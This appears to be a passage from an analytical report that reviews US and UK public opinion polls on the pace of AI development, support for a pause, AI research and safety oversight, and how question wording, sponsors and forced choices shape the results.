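| 17–23 Feb 2026 | US adults | Pew Research Center | Is AI advancing "too quickly", "at about the right pace" or "too slowly"? | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| 12–15 Dec 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Beacon Research and Shaw & Company for Fox News | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
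| 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025 | 2,000 adults | Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute (advocacy) | "Immediate pause until safety is proven" | Just under two-thirds support |
| 30 July–4 Aug 2025 | 1,509 adults | Verasight | Temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | 67% in favour, 16% against, 17% not sure |
| 2025 | US public | Axios Harris | Get AI right even if slower, or advance rapidly despite errors? | 77% get it right, 23% advance rapidly |
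| July 2023 | 1,001 voters | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute (advocacy) | Slow AI development down or speed it up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |

*Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) gives the sample size for *The Economist*'s poll. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) covers the Bores poll, sponsored by a new organisation that Alex Bores started. The AI industry had opposed Bores when he ran for Congress in New York and lost.

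### How much the sponsor matters

The advocacy pollsters do not consistently report more hostility to AI than other pollsters. About half of respondents in the Bores poll said AI is moving too fast, the lowest figure in the table, compared with 63–65% for Pew, YouGov and AP-NORC. The Bores poll sampled registered voters instead of all adults, which may account for part of the gap. Data for Progress and the Future of Life Institute found about as much support for a pause as Verasight, which sponsored its own survey and does not campaign on AI. The three polls asked about different proposals, so the similarity in their results may be partly coincidence.

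In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% favored slowing AI development, a smaller share than in the Fox News and Axios Harris polls. Those two pollsters tied slower development to safety or quality, which probably made that option easier to choose.

Sponsors may have more influence over which questions get asked. Every poll described here that asks about banning or preventing superintelligence comes from an advocacy pollster or from Bryson Gillette, a communications firm that has worked for one. Their results broadly agree, but there is no similar question from Pew, AP-NORC or another disinterested pollster to compare them with.

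Sponsors also choose which results to highlight. The Future of Life Institute (2025) emphasized that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe. That figure includes the 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it, so the summary makes the 64% look united and understates the opposition of nearly half of them.

The institute also highlighted that only 5% supported the current course of fast, unregulated development. In another part of the survey, where people rated several approaches separately, 39% of those who knew least about AI's abilities supported unrestricted development, and an immediate pause was their second most popular approach. Some of them may have been agreeing with whatever they read, in which case the survey overstates support for both approaches.

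These results don't show how much people care. In the Bores poll, AI came last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about. Mousicos suggests that fears about AI could influence the midterm elections, but a voter can oppose superintelligence and still choose a candidate for other reasons. Broad support for a pause might therefore put less pressure on politicians than one would expect from a figure like 67%.

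### Before and after the summer of 2026

The share of people who think AI is moving too fast was 63% in February 2026, 65% around the end of May and 64% in late September. Three pollsters produced these figures using different answer options, and differences between their methods could hide a real change or create a false one. None of them published results for the same question about pace from both before and after OpenAI's and Anthropic's accidents that summer, so the polls cannot show whether opinion changed after the accidents.

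YouGov's figures show why identical wording matters. In its poll of 9–11 May, 71% thought AI was advancing too fast, compared with 65% three weeks later. With two random samples of about 1,600 people, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 points. YouGov describes the two questions as similar, so a difference in wording may have caused the fall, though a real change in opinion may have contributed. A 6-point rise after the summer would have been just as hard to interpret if the questions had only been similar.

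Polls about extinction can suggest a trend in the same misleading way. In YouGov's May–June poll, 22% agreed that everyone on Earth would die if anybody built a superintelligence. In an October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 33% of Americans thought the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. These figures don't show a rise of 11 points in four months, because the polls asked about different claims. A person can see a high risk of extinction without believing that it is certain to follow from superintelligence, so more people would probably have agreed with the October statement even in May.

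Pollsters have repeated some other questions about AI, but these do not settle the matter either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares answers from February and March with those from June and July. Its second round ended on 19 July, before Anthropic disclosed its incidents and most of the news about OpenAI's came out. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, most sharply among young adults. Gallup asked about topics such as AI's overall impact and how businesses use it, and people can lose trust in businesses without wanting a pause.

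Worry about AI was growing well before the summer of 2026. Fox News found in December 2025 that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. Support for slowing AI down was already high in July 2023, when the AI Policy Institute found 72% in favour, so later events had less room to raise it.

Even if pollsters had repeated a question exactly, they would have had trouble isolating the effect of the incidents. By the time AP-NORC began its survey in late September, Amodei had called for companies to slow down, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning, and President Trump had rejected a slowdown. Any of these could have raised support for a pause, and Trump's opposition might also have lowered it among his own voters. To separate these effects, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question every week or two from June onwards,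 and ask which of the events people had heard about.

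## Polls on support for AI research

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but most also support AI research when pollsters don't mention a pause. The most detailed evidence comes from a University of Wisconsin–Madison web survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, in which 61% supported research involving AI and 19% opposed it (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*).

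### The Wisconsin survey

Respondents rated each statement on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The table combines the three degrees of agreement into one figure and the three degrees of disagreement into another. It also slightly shortens the statements.

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| I support research that involves AI | 61.2% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
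| I support industry funding for this research | 52.0% | 23.7% | 24.2% |
| I support federal funding for this research | 46.5% | 21.3% | 32.2% |
| Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |
| Humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of AI | 26.7% | 29.6% | 43.8% |
| Humanity should not have the power to create AI | 28.9% | 24.9% | 46.2% |
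| Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create AI | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |

Most of the support for research is mild. The most common answer was "somewhat agree", at 28%, and only 10% strongly agreed. People who tend to agree with whatever they read may have raised total support. But all three statements about research and its funding begin "Overall, I support", so this tendency cannot explain why federal funding was less popular than research.

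At least about 15% of the sample must have supported the research without supporting federal money for it. Industry funding was more popular, so some of them may think AI companies can afford to pay. Others may dislike government spending in general. Low support for public funding is therefore a poor measure of opposition to the research.

People were more willing to accept the creation of AI than to call it a moral duty. Half rejected the idea that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, but respondents overall were almost evenly split on whether it would be irresponsible not to create it.

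Many supporters of research also expect AI to cause harm. In the same survey, 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences. Since 61.2% and 69.5% add up to 130.7%, at least 30.7% of respondents agreed with both statements, which is about half of those who supported research. The survey did not cover their reasons. They may believe, in line with the safety-requires-research argument, that research will help people avoid the harm, or they may accept some harm in return for new medicines or other benefits.

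In Verasight's poll from the summer of 2025, 67% favoured a temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks. By the same arithmetic, if both samples represent the same public, at least 28% of American adults supported both that pause and research involving AI. This figure is approximate because different people answered the two surveys.

The Wisconsin report's tables of support for research by party, age, gender, education and income are unreliable. They show total support of 46.5%, which is the figure for federal funding, and almost all their numbers match the federal-funding tables. The report's summary gives graduates' support as 54.5% for research and 68.7% for federal funding, but the federal-funding table has 54.5%, so Eom and colleagues probably swapped the two figures. These mistakes do not affect the overall results above.

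### What people may have had in mind

The phrase "research that involves artificial intelligence" covers much more than research on AI capabilities and safety. A hospital that uses AI to look for tumours in old scans is doing research that involves AI, even if nobody there learns anything about how AI works. Someone who approves of this project has good reason to agree with the statement, whatever they think of companies that train frontier models.

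Before asking their questions, Eom and colleagues showed everyone a description of AI. Its main examples were self-driving cars, photo apps that recognise faces, and apps that recommend films or music. It also listed medical research, the military and law enforcement as areas that can use AI. It did not mention chatbots or the training of more powerful models, so it gave respondents no reason to think of frontier training. It did say that some AI can work without human supervision and replace people in many tasks, which may have put some respondents off, but the description as a whole could have moved support in either direction.

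Medical uses of AI are among the most popular that pollsters have tested. In March 2023, the British polling company Public First asked UK adults what they would like to use AI for. Its report, *What does the public think about AI? UK, 2023*, shows that 52% chose early warnings of new medical conditions and 21% chose drafting emails at work. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026, and The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* describes them as open to AI's medical benefits but wary of its broader social costs.

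People are more cautious about AI that would make decisions about patients. Public First's *What does the public think about AI? US, 2024* found that only 37% of Americans supported using AI for diagnosis, but 70% did if a human doctor double-checked the result. Medical research probably worries people less than AI diagnosis, because a mistake is less likely to reach a patient directly.

In the same poll, 44% of respondents said they had not known that leading AI laboratories were trying to create superintelligence, and only 23% thought that trying was a good idea. *2024 state of ai uk* (2024) reported similar British figures of 40% and 21%. People who have never heard of this goal can support "AI research" without meaning to support superintelligence. News coverage since 2024 has probably made the goal better known, so fewer people may now answer this way.

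The 2024 US report uses the term "AI research" loosely. Its foreword describes the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter as a demand for a six-month pause on AI research, but the letter's proposed pause covered only the training of the most powerful systems. The report also introduces its policy questions as covering "a pause on new research", but then lists a ban. Since these proposals are mixed up even in a published report, respondents with a few seconds for each question probably confuse them too.

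### Banning research or paying for more of it

Public First has asked Americans whether the government should ban new AI research and whether it should pay for more. In its *Poll on Artificial Intelligence (USA)*, from March 2023, 2,052 adults scored each policy from 1 (a very bad idea) to 7 (a very good idea). In the table, scores of 5 to 7 count as in favour and scores of 1 to 3 as against. In 2024, respondents could instead say that a policy should happen now, was unnecessary now but might be needed later, or was a bad idea.

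| US poll | Policy | In favour | Against | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Ban new research into AI | 24% | 48% | 29% |
| March 2023 | Increase government funding of AI research | 31% | 41% | 28% |
| 2024 | Ban new research into AI | 22% (now) | 35% | 43% |
| 2024 | Increase government funding of AI research | 22% (now) | 34% | 44% |

In both years, more people opposed a ban than wanted one, and the same was true of extra government funding. Many respondents evidently preferred to leave things roughly as they were. In 2023, at least 17% must have called a ban a bad idea without calling more funding a good one. When the same poll asked about the speed of advanced AI development, 39% wanted to keep the current pace, 33% wanted to slow down and 11% wanted to speed up.

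Opposition to a ban fell from 48% to 35% between the two polls, but this may not reflect a change of opinion. In 2024, people who did not want an immediate ban could say that they might accept one later, and about half of respondents were open to each of these policies being necessary at some point.

A ban on new research would also go much further than most campaigners for a pause propose. It would stop safety research and medical research, and the question gave no date or condition for lifting it. Someone who wants companies to stop training stronger models could reasonably call this ban a bad idea. So the 22% is a poor estimate of support for a pause, and the 35% is a poor estimate of support for continuing all AI research.

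The low support for funding may partly reflect attitudes to taxes and spending. In 2024 a new tax on AI models was similarly unpopular, with 24% wanting it now and 32% calling it a bad idea. The report's foreword, by the director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, urges America to stay on the frontier of AI development. If the think tank's enthusiasm influenced the poll, support for public funding was still low.

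Public First's UK poll in March 2023 sampled 2,003 adults, according to Murphy (2023), *New Polling on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Of these, 42% wanted more government funding of AI research, 11 points more than in the United States, and 20% thought a ban on new research was a good idea. Public First's *What does the public think about AI? US, 2023* reports only that a fifth of Americans considered more funding a very bad idea, so the difference in support is hard to see from the two countries' written reports. In 2024, a ban on new research was the only policy tested in Britain that more people called a bad idea than a good one.

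Support for science in general is not a reliable guide to support for AI research, because people could easily want more money for cancer research and none for AI. In January 2026, Zogby Analytics surveyed 1,007 adults for Research!America, an organisation that campaigns for health research. Research!America's *National Survey Shows Americans Want Congress to Invest More in Science* (2026) mainly reports that Americans want Congress to spend more on science and technology. But 49% of respondents saw AI more as a risk than as a potential improvement to their lives, up from 33% in 2020.

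Pollsters have rarely repeated a simple question about AI research, so it is unclear whether support has changed. AI Impacts lists a 2017 Morning Consult poll in which 51% supported AI research and 32% opposed it. The Wisconsin survey found more support and less opposition eight years later, but it used different wording and showed people a description first.

### Support for further development

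A question about AI "development" comes closer to what AI companies do than one about "research". Since April 2024, Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, has asked 11 American adults each day how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". In *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) scores the answers from −3 for strong disagreement to +3 for strong agreement. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had taken part.

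The average score was 0.99 over the first 30 days and 0.46 over the last 30, so support had roughly halved but was still slightly positive. The score rose until about April 2025 and then fell by about one point a year. Jones expects it to be close to zero in December 2026 and negative in 2027, though he admits this prediction only extends the recent trend.

Jones gives margins of error of about 0.05 for these averages, which looks too small, since each average comes from about 330 people whose answers ranged from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The fall would still be clear if the margins were three times as wide. The participants also came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and may well be more comfortable with technology than most Americans.

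Jones concludes that rapid progress in AI has not yet made people want a pause. His question cannot establish this, because a person can support further development and still want companies to stop for a year first. Pollsters who ask about a pause directly have found broad support for one. His results do show that support for development was falling before the incidents of summer 2026 became public.

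### Safety research and public institutes

Few polls ask about research meant to make AI safer. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy pollster, asked 1,228 people about the US AI Safety Institute. This was a government body that evaluated AI systems and wrote voluntary safety standards. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year. AIPI's *Toplines* give these results:

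| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise the institute in law, so that it would survive a change of administration | 56% | 12% | 32% |
| Pass a bill that does this and adds testing facilities, prizes for AI breakthroughs, research datasets and international cooperation | 47% | 16% | 38% |
| Create an independent foundation to support NIST with private and charitable money | 43% | 18% | 39% |

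Supporters outnumbered opponents each time, but around a third or more of respondents were unsure. Many had probably never heard of the institute before reading AIPI's description, which listed its aims but no arguments against it. Support might have been lower if respondents had also read critics' views.

The bill, which would have made the institute permanent and done several other things, was 9 points less popular than authorising the institute alone. Perhaps the prizes for "AI breakthroughs" put people off because they sound like money for capability research. People may equally have disliked the bill's cost or its long list of provisions. To find out whether the prizes mattered, AIPI would have had to show some respondents the bill without them.

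The contrast was sharper in Public First's 2024 poll, in which 59% of Americans wanted governments to immediately create an international organisation to monitor AI safety and security, while 22% wanted them to immediately increase funding of AI research. Monitoring is not quite the same as research, and the question about the organisation did not mention money. Still, people may be much more willing to support public work on AI when they know its purpose is safety. The Wisconsin results fit this explanation, since respondents who chose five principles to guide AI research and development tended to favour safety, transparency and accountability.

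Support for testing is higher still. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 American adults wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before companies deploy them. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 65% of American voters preferred compulsory government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review. The *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, which the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned in 2023, found widespread support for safety testing in nine countries.

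Testing a model for dangerous abilities is a form of safety research, so these polls show support for at least one kind. But respondents may think of it as an inspection, like a safety check on a car, rather than research into how AI works. People can want compulsory inspections without wanting to pay for interpretability research that may take years and find nothing useful.

None of these polls asked whether the government should spend more on AI safety research. Most of the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed wanted this research to have higher priority, and the public might well agree.

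### An argument that pollsters have not tested

None of these polls asked the public whether research should continue so that people can understand AI and avoid harm from it. Public First's March 2023 US poll seems a likely place for such a question because its 164 tables cover a wide range of subjects, including some far from policy. Its policy questions are about banning new research, increasing funding, creating a regulator, taxing AI models and using AI in schools. No table title mentions continuing research to avoid harm. A few titles consist only of "which of the following comes closest to your view", but most of these belong to groups of questions about schools, jobs or particular uses of AI. Public First's report on the UK poll also describes questions about a ban, funding and a regulator, but none about continuing research to avoid harm.

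The closest question comes from AIPI's January 2025 poll. It described a ban on building AI systems larger than existing ones until "more research has been conducted" to prove that more powerful models would be safe. Between this and no regulation of AI systems themselves, 48% chose the ban, 18% chose no regulation and 34% were not sure.

Like the safety-requires-research argument, this ban relies on research to make AI safe, but it would halt the training of larger models in the meantime. The answers don't show whether people liked the research, the halt or both. Some probably chose the ban just because they disliked the alternative, which was no regulation. When AIPI offered the same respondents compulsory safety measures as the alternative, 20% chose the ban and 58% chose the safety measures.

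The Wisconsin statement that it would be irresponsible not to create AI cannot replace a direct question either. The statement is based on AI's benefits, while the argument that safety requires research starts from AI's dangers. Someone who wishes nobody had invented AI could reject the Wisconsin statement and still think that scientists must study the systems that now exist.

In 2024 Public First showed people arguments for and against putting America's lead in AI first. The choice was between staying ahead of countries like China and developing AI responsibly, and people agreed almost equally with the arguments on both sides. One of the arguments may have mentioned the need to understand AI, but the report does not include their text.

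When Jones and Public First asked people to explain their answers, a few wrote, without being asked about it, that nobody understands AI or its effects well enough. In the published examples, respondents give this as a reason to be careful or to oppose further development, but a few selected quotations cannot show how most people would respond to the opposite conclusion.

A proper test would need more than one version of the argument. A pollster could tell a random half of the sample that scientists must keep studying today's most capable AI systems to make AI safe, and tell the other half that companies must keep building more capable systems for the same reason. Both halves should also be able to answer "don't know". If the first version proved much more popular, many people who support research for the sake of safety would probably also accept a pause on training.

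## How question wording and forced choices change the answers

In April 2023, pollsters asked five groups of Americans within two weeks about a six-month pause on some AI development, and support ranged from 51% to 69%. AI was much less capable then, so these figures are a poor guide to opinion today. But YouGov ran part of the comparison as an experiment, so we can estimate how much of the difference came from the wording.

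### The pause question of April 2023

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults the first version of the question on 3 April, shortly after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter. YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause on certain large AI systems, citing fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of those asked, 69% supported a pause and 13% opposed it.

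These respondents had heard what supporters of a pause feared, but nothing from anyone who disagreed. To test whether this had influenced the result, YouGov polled another 1,000 people from 7 to 11 April and randomly gave each person one of three wordings. One group saw only the question. Another saw the original wording, which mentioned the technology leaders and their fears. The third also read that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened AI research that could bring "enormous social and economic benefits".

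In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) report another version of the question, which the think tank Rethink Priorities put to 2,444 adults on 14 April. They told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without saying how many, and briefly described the opposing view of "other technology leaders".

| Poll | What respondents read first | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
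|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | The leaders' letter and their fears | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Nothing | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The leaders' letter and their fears | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter, the fears and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities, 14 April | Some leaders' support and other leaders' disagreement | 51% | 25% | 67% |

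Support varied by only 4 points among YouGov's three random groups. If each group had about 333 people, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 7 points, so the poll gave no good evidence that the wording mattered. But the groups were too small to rule out that mentioning the technology leaders raised support by as much as 11 points.

The critics' reply came closer than the other wordings to the argument that research must continue, and adding it lowered support by one point. However, the critics defended research for its benefits, and respondents were not told that research might be needed to make AI safe.

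### Why separate polls are weaker evidence

YouGov used the same wording for one of its later groups as it had on 3 April, but support was 8 points lower. With samples of these sizes, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points, so something other than the wording must have changed.

Several things could explain the difference. The first poll covered all adults and the second only adult citizens. People in the first poll had just answered a question about whether AI would overtake human intelligence. Those in the second had answered a series of questions about nine ways humanity might end, including nuclear war and an asteroid, which may have made AI seem less urgent by comparison. The polls were also a few days apart, and news in between could have affected the answers.

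YouGov's comparison of randomly assigned groups suggests that mentioning technology leaders changed support by about 4 points, if it had any effect. If YouGov had instead run only the first poll and, a week later, a second one that didn't mention the leaders, support would have fallen from 69% to 57%, and a reader might have attributed all 12 points to the leaders' influence. Random assignment gives a better estimate because the groups answer in the same week, after the same earlier questions, and differ only by chance in age, politics and other characteristics.

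This makes it hard to interpret Rethink Priorities' lower figure. Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral wording may explain it, but they also recruited people differently and offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose. A neutral answer probably attracts some people who would otherwise say they "somewhat" support a pause, but it cannot explain why opposition was higher than in any of YouGov's groups.

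Elsey and Moss also compared their results with a Monmouth University poll from three months earlier. Both polls asked, in very similar words, about a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth found 55% in favour and Rethink Priorities found 70%. The gap was wider on whether AI would do more good than harm, which 9% expected in Monmouth's poll and 48% in Rethink Priorities'. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have frightened people, and had offered fewer possible answers, but Elsey and Moss could not tell what caused the difference.

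A 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, listed by the research group AI Impacts, asked instead about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research". 49% supported it and 25% opposed it. Taken literally, the proposal would have legally stopped safety research on advanced AI as well as capability research. That may have lowered support, although the comparison is again between separate polls.

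In all these versions, supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more. Support ranged from about half of the public to more than two-thirds, depending on the pollsters' choices.

Elsey and Moss warned that some of the answers may have been pseudo-opinions, because the subject was complicated and new to most respondents. YouGov found a sign of this in its second poll. Early in the poll, 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, but later 66% were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. Anyone with the second concern has reason to have the first, so many people evidently became concerned only when asked about a specific cause.

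### Opinion before and after the news

One or two sentences may be too little to change anyone's mind. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with threats to human survival, tested whole news articles and videos. It asked 300 American residents, recruited through the paid-survey website Prolific, about a pause before and after they saw a news item. In one item, Stuart Russell explained on CNN why AI experiments had to stop for a time.

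The question was whether laboratories should stop training AI systems more capable than GPT-4 for at least six months, which was more specific than YouGov's question. People could answer yes, no or maybe.

| Answer | Before the news item | After the news item |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24% | 39% |
| Maybe | 37% | 34% |
| No | 39% | 27% |

Support for having the government impose a pause if the laboratories did not act quickly rose from 22% to 35%. The organisation concluded that news about the dangers of AI can change people's views on a pause.

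That is plausible, but this study is weak evidence for it. The published account does not mention a comparison group that answered twice without seeing the news. People who have just watched an expert call for a pause, and who then get the same question again, can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. The second set of answers also cannot show whether the effect lasted. Each survey had only 50 participants, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points, so the differences between news outlets mean little. (The account also lists seven news items, which would require 350 participants at 50 each.)

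A commenter on the study pointed out that its sample came from Prolific, whose users are unusually liberal and well educated, and that the organisation had not weighted the answers to correct for this. Elsey and Moss also used Prolific, but they adjusted their results to match the population.

Of those who answered before the news, only 24% said yes to a pause, while YouGov found at least 57% in support that same month. The samples were very different, but the "maybe" option probably accounts for much of the gap. Some people who told YouGov they would "somewhat" support a pause might well have said "maybe" in this survey.

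A better experiment would randomly show some people the arguments for a pause, others the arguments against it, and others nothing. Two recent studies used parts of this approach on other subjects. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on what 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy know and believe about AI and automation. In 2025 the University of Maryland gave 1,202 Americans arguments for and against several proposals, after experts from each side had checked the arguments for balance. Of these respondents, 74% then favoured working for a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. They had thought about the objections, so their answers are probably less superficial than those in an ordinary poll. But since they all received arguments from both sides, the result does not show how much either set influenced them.

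### The price of caution

When pollsters make people choose between two positions, they also decide which drawbacks to attach to each. Axios' *Americans to business* reports the 2025 Axios Harris poll, in which caution would delay breakthroughs and speed would bring mistakes. Public First gave caution a more serious drawback in 2024, when it told Americans that responsible development might let countries like China take the lead. TIME reports two similar questions from an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,040 Americans in June 2024. The table also includes the Fox News question from December 2025.

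| Poll | Cautious option | Faster option | Chose caution | Chose speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage its risks | Develop it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | 20% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Get AI right first time, even if breakthroughs come later | Speed up breakthroughs, even if companies make mistakes | 77% | 23% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Take a careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Move as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first | 75% of both Democrats and Republicans | Not reported |
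| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Use America's lead to stop any country building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% | 23% |
| Public First, 2024 | Develop AI responsibly, even if this means slowing down and letting countries like China lead | Develop AI rapidly to have the world's most powerful systems | 35% | 43% |

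Public First is the only pollster here that found more support for speed. The mention of China alone does not seem to explain this, because Fox News also mentioned China and found a large majority for caution. The Fox News question gave staying ahead as a reason to choose speed, but a respondent could choose careful development and still hope that America would stay ahead. To choose caution in Public First's question, respondents had to accept that China might win.

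Both of the AI Policy Institute's questions made caution easier to choose, because people could choose it without conceding anything to China. In the first, the careful approach would protect Americans from terrorists and hostile countries, with no drawback mentioned. In the second, America would use its lead to hold everyone back, so China would not get ahead.

Other differences between the polls may have contributed. Public First asked its question a year and a half before Fox News did, and 22% of its respondents chose neither side, whereas the Axios Harris results include no undecided respondents. But even among Public First respondents who took a side, only 45% chose caution, which is so far below the other results that mentioning the loss of America's lead probably explains at least part of the difference. To measure how much, a pollster would have to give randomly assigned groups the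 same two options and mention that loss to only one group.

Words like "careful" can help either side. In the same Public First poll, 60% agreed that America should move cautiously before creating new laws on AI. Opponents of regulation could cite that figure, just as campaigners for a pause could cite the 77% in the Axios Harris poll.

A more recent AI Policy Institute poll, of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, shows how the same people can seem to put either security or speed first (full wording in AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026). When voters chose between keeping America's strategic advantage and giving developers freedom to innovate, 71% chose the advantage and 17% the freedom. In another question, after reading that some leaders wanted speed in order to stay ahead of foreign competitors, 69% chose government safety reviews and 19% chose helping American companies develop AI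 quickly. At least 40% of the sample must have chosen both the strategic advantage and the safety reviews. A politician could quote only the first result to claim that voters want to win the race with China, or only the second to claim that they want to slow it down.

Question wording also affects answers about international agreements. In May 2026 Fox News asked voters whether America should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently, and they split 51% to 49%. A month later the AI Policy Institute asked whether America should work with other countries on shared safety standards, and gave arguments for and against. Support was 55%, opposition 26%, and 19% were not sure. Acting independently appeals to people for reasons that have little to do with AI, so the Fox News wording gave voters an extra reason to reject coordination. The institute also let people say they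 were unsure. Neither pollster asked about a joint pause by several countries, but a poll about one would involve the same choices of wording and answer options.

### How the alternative changes support for a ban

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll also offers an unusually good view of what happens to support for a halt when the alternative changes. The institute described three approaches to regulating AI and asked about them in pairs:

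- **No regulation:** the law would place no requirements on AI systems, and users would be responsible for any illegal activity.
- **Guardrails:** companies would have to build in safety measures against extreme risks.
- **A ban:** nobody could build systems more powerful than today's "for the time being", until more research proved that such systems would be safe.

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives these results:

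| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | About 20% |
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when guardrails replaced no regulation as the alternative. The same people answered both questions in succession, so a different sample or a change in the news cannot explain the fall. At least two-thirds of those who preferred the ban to no regulation did not prefer it to guardrails.

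The institute interprets the 63% as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a demand for prohibition. This seems right, and its January 2025 poll supports it. Between the two polls, support for a ban rose by 15 points, from 48%, when the alternative was no regulation, but by only 1 point, from 20%, when it was compulsory safety measures. People apparently became more worried about having no rules at all, but hardly any more willing to choose a ban when they could have safety measures instead. (The two polls may not be fully comparable, because the earlier ban applied to "larger" systems and the later one to "more powerful" systems.)

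The wording favored guardrails, however. According to the institute's report, its central questions presented regulation together with the argument against it. These three choices described guardrails as requiring models to include protections against helping to create biological weapons and against "evading human control", but mentioned no drawback, such as slower development or higher costs.

Developers do not yet know how to guarantee the second of these. If guardrails worked as described, there would be much less reason for a pause, and respondents who trusted the description could choose safety without giving anything up. Many supporters of a pause believe that companies cannot deliver such guardrails. The result therefore shows that most voters prefer working safety measures to a halt, but not what they would choose if experts told them the measures might fail.

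The institute found the same pattern with data centres. When the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, 57% of voters preferred to ban new ones from their community. Only 38% preferred the ban when the alternative was data centres with guardrails, although the ban was described the same way. These guardrails could include support for workers who needed retraining, which may have won over some people who cared more about jobs than safety.

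The institute asked eight questions about oversight and found support of between 59% and 78%. The questions covered different policies, including tests for national security, a formal review before release, and safety standards set by the government, so the results show that many kinds of oversight are popular. The institute also concludes that support survives changes in wording, but to test that, it would have had to describe one policy in several ways to random groups, as YouGov did in 2023.

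### Several opinions in one answer

A double-barrelled question, which asks for one answer to several things, can also hide differences in opinion. In Pulse, a regular survey by Rethink Priorities, 2,818 American adults rated several statements about AI from −3 to +3 between February and April 2025, with positive scores meaning agreement. One double-barrelled statement was that AI could become a significant danger to humanity, and that research, regulation or pauses were needed. It averaged 1.2. A statement in favour of accelerating AI to gain its benefits, instead of focusing on the risks, averaged −0.3.

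Someone who wants more safety research but no pause can agree with the first statement, and so can someone who wants to halt all training immediately. The 1.2 is good evidence that people take the danger seriously and want someone to act on it, but it cannot show how many want research, how many want a pause, and how many want both.

The statement about acceleration has a similar problem. A person who wants faster AI and also more attention to its risks can only partly agree with it, so the negative average reflects views about ignoring risks as well as about speed.

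An average also hides how much people disagree. If the public were sharply divided, with 70% giving a score of +3 and the other 30% giving −3, the average would be 1.2. It would also be 1.2 if people almost completely agreed, with 80% giving +1 and 20% giving +2.

Half of the people who rated Rethink Priorities' statements saw one that expressed concern about problems such as biased algorithms and privacy violations. The other half saw a version that put these problems ahead of more speculative dangers. Agreement averaged 1.4 for the simple version but fell to 1.0 for the comparison. People who agreed with either version also tended to agree that AI poses a significant danger. Much of the public evidently shares both concerns, though activists sometimes treat them as rivals. Setting research against a pause in a poll may have a similar effect, but we can't infer that from a question about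 ethics.

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 84% of respondents agreed with another double-barrelled statement, that there was a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI and that Congress should make sure this risk was addressed. Some of them may doubt that the risk is serious but see no harm in Congress looking into it.

In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Since only 21% preferred a ban to guardrails, at least 61% agreed with this condition without choosing the ban. Their answers may be consistent, because the ban covered any AI more powerful than today's systems, even if it was still less intelligent than humans, and the guardrails were supposed to keep AI under control. Some people may also have agreed with the statement because they tend to agree with statements in general.

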